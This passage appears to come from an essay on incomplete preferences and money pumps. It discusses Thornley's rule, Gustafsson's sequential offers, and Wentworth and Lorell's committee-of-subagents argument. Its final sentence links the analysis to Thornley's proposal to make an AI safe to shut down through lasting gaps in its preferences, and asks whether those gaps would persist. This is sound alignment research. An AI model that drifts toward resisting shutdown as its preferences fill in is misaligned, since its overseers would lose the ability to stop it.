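Thornley argues that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows all the offers in advance and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule excludes B because it is worse than A. If C were worse than B, it would be worse than A too. The agent would have foreseen that both were worse than A and would not have turned A down.

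Gustafsson has a more elaborate series of offers in which the loss is not optional. Let A⁻⁻ be slightly worse than A⁻, and B⁻ slightly worse than B. The agent can stop at any point by accepting the offer:

1. Accept A⁻, or continue.
2. Accept A⁻⁻, or continue.
3. Accept B, or continue.
4. Choose between A and B⁻.

Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to continue if this might lead to something worse than the offer and can't lead to anything better. At the last step the agent might choose either A or B⁻. Continuing at the third step could therefore lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, or to A, which is not better than B, so the agent would accept B. At the second step it therefore chooses between A⁻⁻ and B, and might take either. Continuing at the first step could then lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, or to B, which is not better than A⁻. So the agent accepts A⁻ immediately, although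 A was available for free.

Thornley's rule blocks this argument too. An agent that has turned down B won't choose B⁻ at the last step, and one that has turned down A⁻ won't accept A⁻⁻. Continuing at the first step can then lead only to A or B, so the agent has no reason to accept A⁻. Gustafsson's argument excludes the rule by assuming *decision-tree separability*, the principle that the rational choice now depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has turned down.

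The dispute is therefore about whether past options may matter. Under the rule, two agents with the same preferences and the same offers may have to act differently because one of them once turned down A. That is odd, but a policy that draws a value function once and keeps it also relies on its history, and remembering the draw prevents waste. A more practical problem is that the agent has to remember everything it has turned down. The rule can also fail when offers come as a surprise. If the agent gives up A for B, and B is then unexpectedly destroyed so that only A⁻ and A⁻⁻ remain, the rule forbids both. Thornley would blame such losses on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. That is a fair defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't give the agent a way to choose.

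### Committees with vetoes

An agent can also avoid the losing trades by keeping what it has whenever two options are unranked. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse, but would trade either for a pizza with both toppings. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto a trade. He argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, and that a finite committee is enough when there are finitely many options.

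Such a committee never trades A for B, so nobody can lead it from A to A⁻. But the option it ends up with depends on the one it starts with. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose traders accept only deals that leave none of them worse off. The same offers can lead to different results depending on how wealth is divided among the traders, so no single value function describes the whole market.

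Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, credits a colleague with persuading him that a committee's members would do better giving up some of their vetoes. In the new example, both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. One member or the other therefore vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni.

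Suppose the committee is offered anchovy in exchange for mushroom 10 times, and pepperoni in exchange for anchovy 20 times. The member who dislikes anchovy agrees to allow every trade from mushroom to anchovy, and the other member agrees to allow each trade from anchovy to pepperoni with a probability of one half. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the committee has as many anchovy pizzas as before but has exchanged 10 mushroom pizzas for 10 pepperoni ones, which both members prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like this have a reason to fill them, and will end up maximising a single value function.

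Lederman's fruit trades illustrate the same point with simpler numbers. Suppose the first trade is worth 4 under function 1 and −2 under function 2, and the second is worth −2 and 4. A committee with vetoes declines both and gets nothing, although accepting both would be worth 2 under each function. Thornley's rule prevents this if the agent knows that both offers are coming. An agent that declines the first trade has then passed up the chance to get 2 under each function, so the rule doesn't allow it to end with 0 under each. It must accept the second trade, which leaves it with −2 under function 1 and 4 under function 2. If the agent doesn't expect the second offer, the rule doesn't stop it from declining both.

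Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch. They assume that the members expect the same offers, which may not be true. They also assume that the members plan ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade. Members who planned ahead while trading might accept a worse pizza to swap it later, and the contract would have to allow for values that change over time.

The argument is persuasive for a policy that can foresee its choices and commit to a plan. If the policy can also randomise, any plan that no other plan beats under every function maximises some weighted sum of the functions. The policy therefore acts as if it had weights within the series of choices the plan covers. But many different weights would qualify, and the policy need not use the same ones for its next, unrelated series. How incomplete its preferences remain depends on how far ahead it plans. This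 matters for Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it safe to shut down, because the proposal requires the gaps to last.
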